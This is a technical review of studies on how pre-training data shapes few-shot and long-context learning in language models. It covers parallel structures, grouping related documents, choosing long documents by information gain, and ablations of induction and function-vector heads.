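Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, began with a specific pattern, the parallel structure, instead of searching for useful passages. They define a parallel structure as two phrases in one context window that follow the same probability distribution. Ordinary text rarely contains anything like a few-shot prompt, but it often contains phrases built on the same template. In one of their examples, "mortality rates again in 2015" is followed a little later by "infant mortality in 2013". A model can use the earlier phrase as an example of how to complete the later one.

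Since two phrases are too few for a statistical test, the researchers used learning itself as the test. Each phrase consists of some preceding text $c$ and a final token $x$. They trained GPT-2 Small for one gradient step on the earlier phrase $(c_f, x_f)$, which changed its weights from $\theta$ to $\theta_f$. They then measured how much this helped with the later phrase $(c_l, x_l)$:

$$\alpha = \ln p(x_l \mid c_l;\, \theta_f) - \ln p(x_l \mid c_l;\, \theta).$$

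If a training step on "mortality rates again in 2015" raises the probability of "2013" after "infant mortality in" from 0.02 to 0.03, the strength of the pair is $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41. The model receives at most 12 tokens of text around the later phrase, which don't include the earlier one, so any benefit has to come through the changed weights.

Testing every pair separately would have taken too much computation, so the researchers trained on 128 earlier phrases at a time. The resulting scores correlated at 0.71 with the exact ones. The method therefore finds a stretch of text that helps with a later phrase, but not which phrase in it is responsible.

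Some of the structures it found were exact repetitions, while others shared only a format, such as a line break followed by a year, or a grammatical pattern, such as a pronoun followed by a verb. Some required knowledge, such as a basketball player's name followed by the position he plays.

To measure how much few-shot learning depends on these structures, Chen and colleagues replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one in the strongest 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of phrase pairs. They then continued training GPT-2 models of 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters on the corrupted text and tested them on nine simple tasks, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. Four were language tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb, and five were operations on arbitrary sequences of words, such as copying the input or repeating its last token.

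Few-shot accuracy, measured as the margin above chance, fell by 51% on average over the four model sizes. Corrupting the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered it by less than 2%. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on 128 examples of each task. After that, models trained on the two kinds of corrupted text had accuracies within about half a percentage point of each other at every size. Models trained on the first kind could therefore still learn the tasks through changes to their weights, but had become much worse at learning them from the prompt.

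### Repetition and distance in the corrupted text

Exact repetition is one kind of parallel structure, and Chen and colleagues tested whether it accounted for the whole effect. They excluded pairs of phrases that end in the same two tokens and corrupted the strongest of the remaining pairs. They also corrupted tokens that depended on earlier text without belonging to a parallel structure. The table gives the average relative fall over all four models, and the margin above chance in percentage points for two of them:

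| Tokens corrupted | Average fall | 345 million parameters | 744 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.8 | 38.6 |
| Random | 1.5% | 34.9 | 42.6 |
| Parallel structures | 51.1% | 16.7 | 24.3 |
| Parallel structures except repeated pairs | 37.9% | 20.8 | 28.6 |
| Other long-range dependence | 17.5% | 28.1 | 37.6 |

So few-shot accuracy depended heavily on patterns other than repeated pairs of tokens. The difference between 51.1% and 37.9% doesn't measure how much of the effect came from repetition, because the researchers used other parallel structures in place of the excluded pairs, keeping the amount of noise the same.

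The experiment also doesn't entirely rule out repetition as a factor. A word that recurs after a different word doesn't count as a repeated pair, so it could still have been corrupted. In the web text that Lindqvist and Orvieto examined, more than half of second mentions were of this kind. Replacing a token also breaks the pair it forms with the next token, and some of those were probably repeated pairs that the researchers meant to spare.

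Surprisingly, repetition in the training text was not enough to preserve few-shot copying. With repeated pairs left intact, accuracy on the copying task still fell by 82%, more than the average for all tasks. Chen and colleagues infer that models generalise between different kinds of parallel structure. Another possibility is that the models could still copy but no longer identified copying as the task from the examples.

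The long-range test used almost the same measure as information gain. For each token, the researchers compared its probability given all the earlier text in the 1,024-token window with its probability given a segment of at most 12 tokens. They corrupted the tokens with the largest gains, leaving parallel structures alone. The two largest models lost only about 3% of their accuracy compared with training on clean text. Training with random noise had unexpectedly improved these models, so their losses against that baseline were larger, at 12% and 9%.

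Chen and colleagues conclude that being long-range is not the only reason parallel structures matter. This is a reasonable reading, but they count anything more than about a dozen tokens back as long-range, so the test provides little evidence about text hundreds of tokens away.

They also report that the two phrases of a parallel structure were 343 tokens apart on average, with a median of 292, and suggest that this distance may help models remember early examples in a prompt. But two positions picked at random in a 1,024-token window are 341 tokens apart on average, with a median of 300. The reported distances are about what chance would produce, so they don't show that parallel structures are especially likely to link distant text. Corrupting nearby and distant structures separately would show whether distance matters.

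### What the noise teaches

Chen and colleagues used models that had already learned to use examples, because training from scratch would have cost too much. They chose random tokens to make the models unlearn this ability. They note that leaving the affected tokens out of the loss would have been gentler and let the models keep it.

This choice limits what the experiment can show about where few-shot learning comes from. A model trained on the corrupted text repeatedly sees a pattern that seems about to continue but is broken off by an unrelated token. It therefore learns that patterns in the context are unreliable, while few-shot prompts depend on the model expecting them to continue. The experiment is good evidence that training against parallel structures damages few-shot learning, but weaker evidence that models acquire few-shot learning from those structures. A model might learn from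 some other kind of text how to use examples, and still lose that ability when trained on the corrupted text.

Random noise is also an imperfect control, because many randomly chosen tokens are hard to predict from context anyway, and corrupting them breaks no pattern. Corrupting tokens with other long-range dependence is a better comparison, since earlier text helps to predict those tokens. This did much less damage than corrupting parallel structures, which suggests that the form of parallel structures matters and not just their predictability.

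### Putting related documents together

Developers can also add useful context by reordering the documents. In *Pre-Training to Learn in Context*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) looked for "intrinsic tasks" in plain text and trained on text grouped by task. In *In-context Pretraining*, Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) grouped documents by subject and trained models of up to seven billion parameters from scratch.

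The training data consisted of 235 million web documents, totalling 306 billion tokens. A separate model turned the first 512 tokens of each document into a vector, and a search found each document's ten nearest neighbours. An algorithm traced a path from neighbour to neighbour, visiting each document once, and the path was then cut into contexts of 8,192 tokens. The control model was trained on the same documents in random order.

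With 32 examples in the prompt, the seven-billion-parameter model averaged 71.3% on seven classification tasks, compared with 66.0% for the control. Its reading comprehension scores rose from 37.6 to 43.2. It did no better than the control on factual questions without supporting text, so the new order seems to have improved its use of context but not its knowledge.

Grouping similar documents can hurt a model if documents recur or near-duplicates remain. When the researchers put each document in a context with its nearest neighbours and let popular documents recur, few-shot accuracy fell to 61.8%, below the control. A smaller model trained without removing near-duplicates had a perplexity of 8.3 on Wikipedia, compared with 7.3 when they were removed and 8.2 when documents were in random order. The researchers suggest that when a context contains near-duplicates, the model may merely copy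 from the earlier one.

These results seem to show that models benefit from useful distant text. Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, found another explanation. When a context contains unrelated documents, the earlier ones distract the model, and grouping related documents reduces the distraction. The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens and added a condition that Shi and colleagues lacked. In this condition, they blocked attention between documents, so that each token could draw only on its own document. The table gives average few-shot accuracy on the same seven tasks:

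| Training context | 2,048-token window | 8,192-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 63.5% | 62.4% |
| Documents from the same source | 65.0% | 66.0% |
| Similar documents | 70.9% | 69.5% |
| Attention between documents blocked | 70.5% | 71.2% |

Blocking attention between documents helped about as much as grouping similar documents, although it gives the model no additional context. Most of the benefit for few-shot learning could therefore come from removing unrelated text. Related documents may still help with tasks that combine several sources. Grouping did better than blocking at both window sizes on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document.

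Zhao and colleagues' results also bear on two of the traits that Han and colleagues identified. With the shorter window, Zipf's coefficient was the same for documents from one source as for documents with attention blocked, yet few-shot accuracy differed by more than five percentage points, so a flatter distribution of tokens can't explain the improvement by itself. Training on random documents, which supplies many distractors, gave the worst accuracy. The models trained without blocking also hadn't learned to ignore irrelevant text. When the researchers put an unrelated document of 256 tokens before a new one, the models still gave the unrelated document roughly half their attention 256 tokens into the new one. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model learns what is relevant from distractors alone, but they agree with Malu and colleagues' results for random examples.

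Adding more documents to a context can hurt performance, even when the aim is to combine them. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) reports that four to six documents per sequence worked best on two sets of HotpotQA-style questions, and that performance declined with more.

Grouping also requires a collection large enough to contain related documents. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had trouble reproducing the benefit with 200 million tokens of web text. They suspected that the sample was too small to contain enough closely related documents. When they took 200 million tokens from a path through a much larger collection, grouping lowered the loss considerably, and the improvement grew as the documents became more closely related.

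They then created related text by having a language model rewrite each document up to 32 times, and joined the versions into one long "megadocument" with the original at the end. Training on these gave a lower loss than training on the same rewrites in random order. They estimated that the megadocuments were equivalent to having 1.64 times as much real data, compared with 1.48 times for the shuffled rewrites. The loss also improved more on documents under about 600 tokens, so the benefit wasn't confined to text with distant context. The study measured loss and accuracy on science and common-sense questions, but didn't test few-shot learning separately.

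Kim and colleagues confirmed that blocking attention between unrelated documents lowers the loss. However, they found that models trained on collections of related news articles did better when they could attend across documents, but only if they trained on the data more than once.

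## Training on text chosen for its dependence on distant context

Training on long sequences takes a lot of compute, so developers usually train a model on short ones first and lengthen its window in a later stage called context extension. This stage requires long documents, but in many of them the early text barely helps predict the later text. Many developers therefore select or construct documents in which the early text helps more. They usually look for a high information gain from long context, but the passages that Han and colleagues found most useful for few-shot learning had a lower gain than average.

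### Tasks that require distant text

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report*, describe how they extended Alibaba's Qwen models to a million tokens. They found natural text to be poor material for this, because it often has weak long-distance associations and a model can predict most of it from nearby words. They added synthetic tasks to their books, papers, web pages and code:

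- filling a gap in a text from what surrounds it
- retrieving the paragraphs that contain a keyword, or that come before or after a given position
- putting shuffled paragraphs back in order

Once the model has found the right place in the text, the retrieval tasks are mostly copying, while reordering also requires it to work out which paragraph leads to which. Yang and colleagues report that the synthetic tasks significantly improved the use of distant text, but their scores don't isolate this effect. On RULER, a benchmark of artificial long-context tasks, the 14-billion-parameter model's score at 128,000 tokens rose from 37.6 to 87.6 as the training sequences grew from 32,768 to 262,144 tokens. This comparison doesn't show how the model would have scored without the synthetic tasks.

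*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of fully open models, describes training exercises that require combining information. The developers had a language model write the exercises about scientific papers and inserted them into the papers' text. Some ask how many times certain words occur in a section. Others turn eight passages about the same phrase into a quiz, a debate or a short summary. Models trained with these exercises scored higher on RULER than models trained on natural documents alone. RULER includes tests of finding the most frequent words in a text, so part of the improvement may come from practice on a similar task.

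### Scoring natural documents

Selecting existing documents requires a score for how much each one depends on its own distant text. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early filter that compares perplexities to find and remove long documents with distracting context. The developers intended it to discard meaningless text, not to select the best documents.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Long Context is Not Long at All*, ranked documents with a method now known as Prospector. It divides a document of 32,768 tokens into 256 segments and compares pairs of them. For a later segment $c_i$ and an earlier one $c_j$, it calculates

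$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(c_i \mid c_j)}{\mathrm{PPL}(c_i)}, \qquad \text{distance} = \frac{i-j}{255},$$

where PPL is perplexity. It adds the two numbers and multiplies the sum by a third, called specificity, which is near 1 if the later segment depends mainly on one earlier segment and 0 if it depends equally on all of them. The document's score is the total over 5,000 randomly sampled pairs, leaving out pairs whose strength is below a threshold.

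Suppose an earlier segment lowers a later one's perplexity from 60 to 45, which gives a strength of 0.25. If the two are 200 segments apart, the pair contributes 1.03 before the adjustment for specificity. An adjacent pair with twice the strength contributes 0.50, so distance can count for more than strength.

The specificity term is meant to penalise repetition. Without it, the top-ranked documents contained many meaningless repeated patterns, and a model trained on the selected half of the documents answered 43.2% of questions about a set of 20 documents correctly. A model trained on a random half scored 43.8%, and one trained on the half selected with the term scored 45.2%. The term penalises only text that repeats throughout a document, so a passage that recurs once, far away, still has high strength, distance and specificity. Strength also compares the earlier segment with no context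 at all, so it includes information that text near the later segment would have supplied anyway.

LongFilter, from Deng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Length*, works on single tokens. It multiplies each token's information gain by the token's probability with the long context, then averages over the document:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p_{\text{long}}(x_t)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{long}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{short}}(x_t)}.$$

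The weighting reduces the influence of tokens that remain unlikely even with the long context. Deng and colleagues used the method to extend Llama-3-8B's context window from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens and reported substantial improvements on three long-context benchmarks.

Key-token density is the share of a document's tokens that meet the two conditions of Fang and colleagues, a gain above 2 nats and a final probability above 0.135. It ignores all smaller effects, while LongFilter includes them. Some invented cases show the difference:

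| Probability, short context | Probability, long context | Contribution to LongFilter's sum | Key token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 4.26 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.35 | No |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.16 | No |

Other selectors use a model's attention instead of its predictions. Examples are *LADM*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, and *LongAttn* (2025), which measures attention over at least 8,192 tokens in the first layer of a Llama model. In a first layer, no earlier head has added anything to the residual stream, so attention can depend only on individual tokens and their positions. A first-layer score may therefore detect repeated or related words better than more complex dependence.

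### Adding text that lowers uncertainty

Jia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EntropyLong*, constructed long documents from short ones. They started with places where a model was unsure what came next, as measured by entropy, the average loss the model would expect from its own probabilities:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t}).$$

The method has four steps:

1. It marks the positions in a document whose entropy is more than two standard deviations above the document's average.
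2. It takes the 16 words on each side of a marked position and retrieves similar texts from a collection of more than a billion documents.
3. It places each retrieved text before the original document and keeps it only if the entropy at the marked position falls by more than 40%.
4. It shuffles the texts it has kept and joins them in front of the original document, making sequences of 128,000 tokens.

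The average gain per verified dependency was 0.68, measured as a relative fall in entropy, so a position with an entropy of 5 would typically drop to 1.6.

Llama-3-8B averaged 87.4 on RULER after training on 4 billion tokens of this text. Without the check in the third step, it averaged 85.8, slightly above the 85.2 for NExtLong, a rival method that mixes related documents with distractors. The check's value is less clear than these averages suggest. With a looser threshold of 20%, the model scored 85.5, slightly below its score without the check, and raising the threshold from 60% to 80% increased the score from 86.1 to 86.5, so differences of about a point may be noise.

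The check also doesn't show what kind of dependence the method creates. Entropy doesn't depend on which word actually comes next, so a retrieved text that made the model more confident in a wrong word would still pass. The search query includes the words at and after the marked position, which favours texts containing the same phrase. Many of the verified dependencies may therefore be cases where the model can copy the phrase from the retrieved text.

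### A controlled comparison

These studies used different models, documents and amounts of training, which makes their results hard to compare. Jia and colleagues removed most of these differences in *Which Long Documents Matter?* In every run, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 6 billion tokens to extend its context to 128,000 tokens. All the selectors chose from the same three million documents, each at least 128,000 tokens long. These included books, manuals, scanned documents, papers and web pages, mainly in English and Chinese, but no code repositories.

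The researchers used HELMET, a benchmark with a wider range of tasks, to choose the settings for key-token density, and looked at RULER only afterwards. To save computation, they scored just the first 64,000 tokens of each document, which took less than half the time and gave nearly the same results as scoring the whole span. The table gives averages over three training runs:

| Training documents | HELMET | RULER |
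|---|---|---|
| Key-token density above 5% | 55.59 | 81.31 |
| LongFilter, highest scores | 53.37 | 79.68 |
| Prospector, top half | 51.98 | 78.41 |
| Random long documents | 51.05 | 78.03 |
| Documents packed together to fill the context | 50.31 | 76.81 |
| Language model as judge, top 5% | 50.18 | 77.46 |
| Compressibility, middle 60% | 50.08 | 77.68 |
| Perplexity, middle 40% | 49.62 | 77.25 |
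| Perplexity, highest 40% | 47.41 | 75.43 |

Only the three methods based on information gain did better than random selection. The advantage of key-token density is much larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was at most 0.8 points on HELMET and 0.3 on RULER. RULER gives the fairer comparison because Jia and colleagues tuned key-token density on HELMET.

The ranking of the three successful methods depends on more than their formulas. Prospector kept half of the documents, while LongFilter's budget covered only about the top 1.5%. Prospector also used a scoring model with 135 million parameters, compared with 26 billion for the other two. A stricter cut-off or a stronger scoring model might have improved its result.

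The judge's task was to detect dependence beyond repetition. It had to decide whether someone who had read only a later fragment would fail to understand it without specific information from an earlier one. Shared topics, similar wording and recurring terms didn't count. Training on the documents it chose worked slightly worse than training on random ones, whereas selecting by information gain, which includes the benefit of copying, was useful. These results fit the idea that repetition over long distances is what helps, but the judge may have been poor at recognising dependence from a sample of short excerpts.

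When the researchers resampled the selected documents to restore the original proportions of books, web pages and papers, HELMET scores changed by at most 0.3 points, so subject matter doesn't explain the advantage of key-token density. They didn't run a similar control for repetition, so the selected documents may have helped because names, phrases or table entries recurred across tens of thousands of tokens.

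Other experiments tested whether the advantage lasts when developers mix in short documents to preserve performance on ordinary tasks. With 10 billion tokens of short text, Qwen2.5-3B scored 49.4 on HELMET. Replacing a third of that text with random long documents raised the score to 50.7, and replacing it with selected long documents raised it to 55.3. Selecting the long documents therefore helped more than simply including them. In two larger models tested at 256,000 tokens, using selected rather than random long documents raised the average RULER score from 85.6 to 87.1 for Qwen3-8B and from 65.7 to 73.0 for OLMo 3-7B. After fine-tuning on instructions, the advantage over random documents shrank to between 0.6 and 1.7 points on two other benchmarks.

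### Which abilities improved

Training on documents with high key-token density mainly improved the model's ability to find information. On HELMET's recall tasks at 128,000 tokens, the model trained on these documents scored 83.5, compared with 62.8 for the model trained on random documents. The difference was only 1.8 points at 8,000 tokens. Recall is one of the five categories in HELMET's average and accounts for about two thirds of the rise in that average at 128,000 tokens.

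The gains in the other categories were much smaller. At 128,000 tokens, ranking documents by relevance and answering questions from retrieved documents improved by about 4 points each, and in-context learning by about 2. Answering questions about a single long document changed by at most 1.1 points at any length. The pattern was the same on RULER, where retrieval improved by about 8 points at 128,000 tokens. Aggregation, which combines information from many places, and variable tracking, which follows a chain of assignments, did not improve consistently and were slightly worse at the longest length. These detailed results come from one training run for each method, so the small differences are uncertain.

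An early result for Prospector also suggests that selection helps most when a model is bad at retrieval. *Long Context is Not Long at All* reports tests of finding one of 300 key-value pairs. Llama-2-7B scored 86.0 after training on the selected half of the documents and 52.6 after training on a random half. Llama-2-13B, which was already good at the task, scored 84.1 with the selected half and 82.2 with a random half.

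### Why OLMo 3 found no advantage

The developers of OLMo 3 also tried filtering documents by key tokens, but none of these filters did better than their standard one, which used the common compression program gzip. The standard filter measured how far gzip could shrink each document and removed the most compressible 20%, which tends to be repetitive, and the least compressible 20%, which is often noise. The key-token filters scored documents by their share of key tokens and by how widely those tokens were spread, then removed either the lowest 20% or both the lowest and highest 20%.

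Jia and colleagues suggest that the cut-offs may explain the different result. In their pool, only 1.7% of documents had a key-token density above 5% when they scored the full 128,000 tokens. Removing the top fifth discards all of these documents, while they make up about 2% of the pool after removing only the bottom fifth.

In a control experiment using the rule that removes both ends, selection by key-token density scored 50.4 on HELMET and 77.9 on RULER, close to gzip's 50.7 and 77.5 and slightly below random selection. Keeping only documents with a density above 5% raised the scores to 56.2 and 81.3, so the measure's usefulness depended on the cut-off.

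This is a good explanation, but it hasn't been shown to be why the filters failed for OLMo 3. The control used a different model and a much broader collection than OLMo 3's scientific papers. The later test on OLMo 3-7B also took its long documents from the broader collection. Testing a strict cut-off on OLMo 3's scientific papers would answer the question.

The comparison with gzip is also a poor measure of distant repetition, because gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes, or roughly 8,000 tokens of English. If a phrase recurs after 50,000 tokens, the repetition may be very useful to a language model, but it doesn't reduce the compressed size.

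### Reconciling high and low information gain

Han and colleagues started from passages that improved few-shot accuracy and found that distant text helped with them less than usual. Jia and colleagues started from documents in which distant text helped a great deal and found that they improved long-context performance. The findings seem to conflict, but the studies differ in nearly every respect:

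| | Han and colleagues | Jia and colleagues, main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Short context | About 128 tokens on average | At least 4,096 tokens |
| Long context | 256 to 1,024 tokens on average | Up to 128,000 tokens |
| Model | OPT, 6.7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters |
| Further training | At most about 4 million tokens | 6 billion tokens |
| Purpose of the training | Small adjustment of a finished model | Extension to a longer window |
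| Basis for selection | Similarity to few-shot gradients | Density of key tokens |
| Main outcome | Few-shot classification | Long-context benchmarks |

The two measures of gain cover separate ranges of distance, because the longest contexts in the first study are shorter than the short context in the second. The first measure can detect a word's dependence on a sentence 600 tokens back but not on one 50,000 tokens back, and the reverse is true of the second. A document could therefore score low on one measure and high on the other. Scoring the same long documents over both ranges would show how often this happens.

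A passage can also contain key tokens when its average gain is small. Suppose distant text raises the log-probability of 5 tokens in every 100 by 4 nats each and lowers that of the other 95 by 0.2 nats each. The average gain is only 0.01 nats, but the key-token density is 5% if those 5 tokens end up likely enough. Counting key tokens in the passages from the OPT study would help show whether the passages contain distractors, as Han and colleagues suggest, or merely irrelevant text.

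The stage of training may matter too. OPT had already learned to use its window of 2,048 tokens, so it may have had little left to learn from passages that obviously benefit from earlier text. A model whose context window is being extended has to use text at distances it has rarely or never encountered, and it may need clear examples. If so, searching for helpful passages early in OPT's training, or while extending its window, should find ones with a higher gain.

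Finally, models may learn different things from the two kinds of text. Selection for high gain mainly improved retrieval and added only about 2 points to in-context learning, the HELMET category closest to the outcome in the OPT study. Training on documents where looking up an earlier name or number helps prediction could improve recall without teaching a model to infer a task from examples. Jia and colleagues tested short tasks without examples in the prompt, so their results don't show whether selection helps or harms ordinary few-shot learning.

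The researchers haven't tested any of these explanations against the others, and several could be true together. Training on documents with a high key-token density did improve retrieval, although some other property of those documents may be responsible, but the link between low gain and few-shot accuracy in the OPT study is only a correlation. A direct test would be to train the same model on high-gain and low-gain text with equal amounts of repetition, then measure both retrieval and few-shot accuracy.

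### Effects on attention heads

Better recall suggests that selection strengthened the heads that copy over long distances, but the main comparison measured only task scores. *EntropyLong* also measured something closer to the mechanism: how much attention a model gave to an answer placed in the same context as a question and irrelevant text. A model trained on EntropyLong's data gave the answer 12.5% to 44.4% more attention than one trained on NExtLong's data, with the largest difference when the answer was in the middle of the context. The researchers didn't identify the heads responsible or disable any of them.

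*Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) measures individual heads after training on synthetic long-context tasks. Retrieval heads attend to relevant information in a long context and copy it to the output. The researchers hypothesized that a model's success after this training depends on how well it adapts those heads. Their experiments don't compare natural documents with high and low information gain, though.

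Without such a comparison, the rise in recall from 62.8 to 83.5 has at least two possible explanations. Training on the selected documents may have led induction heads to match tokens over much longer distances, or later layers may have become better at using the matches those heads already made. Comparing prefix-matching scores between models trained on random and on selected documents, with repeats tens of thousands of tokens apart, would show whether the matching itself had improved.

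## Whether few-shot learning depends on copying

A model that retrieves better from a long context isn't necessarily better at learning a task from examples. Researchers have tested whether copying supports few-shot learning by disabling copying heads in finished models and by training models that gain almost nothing from copying. The results seem to conflict, partly because a model can pass many few-shot tests by repeating a label from the prompt.

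### Disabling induction heads

Olsson and colleagues ablated induction heads only in small models and measured the effect on loss rather than task performance. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured few-shot accuracy in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the output of each head in the top 1% or 3% with that head's average output over other text, so these heads supplied no information about the current prompt. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

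In one of their tasks, the examples label letter sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and random sequences such as "Z E W F" as "Bar", and the model has to label a new sequence. In another, "Foo" marks a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" marks a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The table gives accuracy in percent with ten examples, where guessing would score 50:

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
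|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

In Llama-3-8B, the top 1% is only about ten heads. Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place but blocked their attention from each token to the tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind. For example, a head could no longer attend from "grape" to the animals that had followed other fruits. Blocking this pattern in the top 3% of heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 58.7% on letters and 82.2% on word pairs. In InternLM2-20B, it did more damage than removing the heads altogether. The heads therefore seem to contribute through something like induction, although they match categories as well as identical tokens.

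The effect also appeared in ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B had to judge whether a sentence was subjective, removing the top 1% of heads eliminated 63.8% of the benefit of ten examples, while removing random heads eliminated 11.8%.

All of these tasks are classification, and the right label is normally already in the prompt. When the label is "Foo", the model can't have learned it in training and has to take it from the examples, as in an extractive task. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces how three models with three to four billion parameters each choose between two labels, and describes the heads that retrieve the label as "in effect, induction heads keyed on a class". This looser kind of copying could explain much of what Crosbie and Shutova found. Their results are weaker evidence about tasks where the model has to produce a word that isn't in the prompt.

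Ablation can also lower a score by damaging a model more generally. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) ran similar tasks on Llama-3.1-8B. Disabling one induction head made little difference. Disabling three or more lowered the model's accuracy at labelling patterned letter sequences by 75 to 77 percentage points. But with three heads disabled, the model got better at labelling random sequences, so part of the change was a shift towards one answer. With more heads disabled, the model began to produce broken output, which counted as wrong.

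### Copying without the strongest heads

Removing a few heads can also make copying look unimportant when other heads compensate, as Singh and colleagues found. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) disabled the strongest induction head in each of eight small models and compared the effect with disabling 24 random heads. The test was an artificial copying task, not few-shot learning. The damage was clear in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, smaller in Pythia-410M, and weak or statistically insignificant in the GPT-2 models. Disabling the MLP in the same layer did about as much harm, or more.

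Each of these models had a head with a prefix-matching score of at least 0.87, so the weak effect in GPT-2 probably means that other heads took over. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a similar spread: disabling the top five induction heads removed between 3.6% (in GPT-2-large) and 63.7% of the models' gain from repetition. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a group of 443 heads where the induction heads are concentrated eliminated 97.1% of the gain, while removing the same number of other heads eliminated 2.9%. But the group makes up more than two fifths of the model's heads, so this result doesn't identify a specific mechanism.

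An ablation that leaves few-shot accuracy unchanged is weak evidence that few-shot learning doesn't need copying, unless the researchers also confirm that the model can no longer copy.

### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues looked for heads that tell the model which task the examples demonstrate. They tested each head in three steps:

1. They ran the model on many intact prompts for one task, such as giving opposites, and averaged the head's output at the last token.
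2. They shuffled the answers in other prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task.
3. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced the head's output with the average from the first step, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

In symbols, the effect of head $a$ on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ with correct answer $y$ is

$$p(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a^{\,t}) - p(y \mid \tilde p),$$

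where $\bar a^{\,t}$ is the head's average output for task $t$. Yin and Steinhardt call the average of this effect over tasks and prompts the function-vector score. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues chose the ten heads with the largest effects, out of 448, and added up their average outputs. The sum is the function vector for the task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}.$$

They then added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers, while the model read a prompt with no examples. On queries that each model could answer with ten examples, average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word [word], it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the vector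 for opposites and 67.7% of the time with it.

When the prompt contains no examples, the model can't copy an answer from them, so the vector must work in some other way. Adding it in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that it triggers further computation in the layers that follow. The heads that contribute to it attend mostly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads might, but some of them don't behave like induction heads on other repeated text.

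### Comparing the two kinds of head

Inserting a function vector can make a model perform a task, but this does not show that the model relies on one during normal few-shot learning. To test whether it does, Yin and Steinhardt ranked the heads in models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters by prefix-matching score or by function-vector score, then removed between 1% and 20% of them.

The two rankings overlap very little. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% of both, and in the other five, 5–15% of the heads in the top 2% of one ranking were also in the top 2% of the other. But the scores are correlated, and function-vector heads typically score higher on prefix matching than 90–95% of all heads. Removing many induction heads will therefore also remove some function-vector heads.

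Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations while protecting the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. When they protected the top induction heads and removed function-vector heads, accuracy still dropped sharply. The difference between the two effects grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

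This could explain much of the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who didn't protect function-vector heads. The tasks matter too, because the answer in all of theirs is a label shown in the prompt, while many tasks in the other study require a word that isn't in the prompt.

The comparison gives function-vector heads an advantage, because their score measures how much a head helps with few-shot tasks, whereas the prefix-matching score measures attention to random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for scoring and testing, but heads chosen for helping with one set of few-shot tasks are likely to help with another. This advantage doesn't explain why removing the other induction heads did so little harm.

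Kapl and colleagues ran the same kind of ablation on three models with a 3-billion-parameter reference design. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, and removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. They also measured the damage at each position in the context with 9% of the heads removed. The damage from removing function-vector heads was roughly constant after the early tokens, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. This is what one would expect if induction heads copy, since later tokens have more text to copy from.

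### Induction heads as a stepping stone

Copying heads might still be necessary during training, even if few-shot learning in the finished model hardly depends on them. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high prefix-matching scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, while no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

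Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more complex one. They think it less likely that the changing heads do both jobs at once, because removing function-vector heads with low prefix-matching scores still does a lot of harm. But some of these heads had low prefix-matching scores throughout training, which is also a problem for Yin and Steinhardt's own suggestion.

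The order in which heads appear can't establish that one kind needs the other. Yin and Steinhardt propose suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

### Training without a reward for copying

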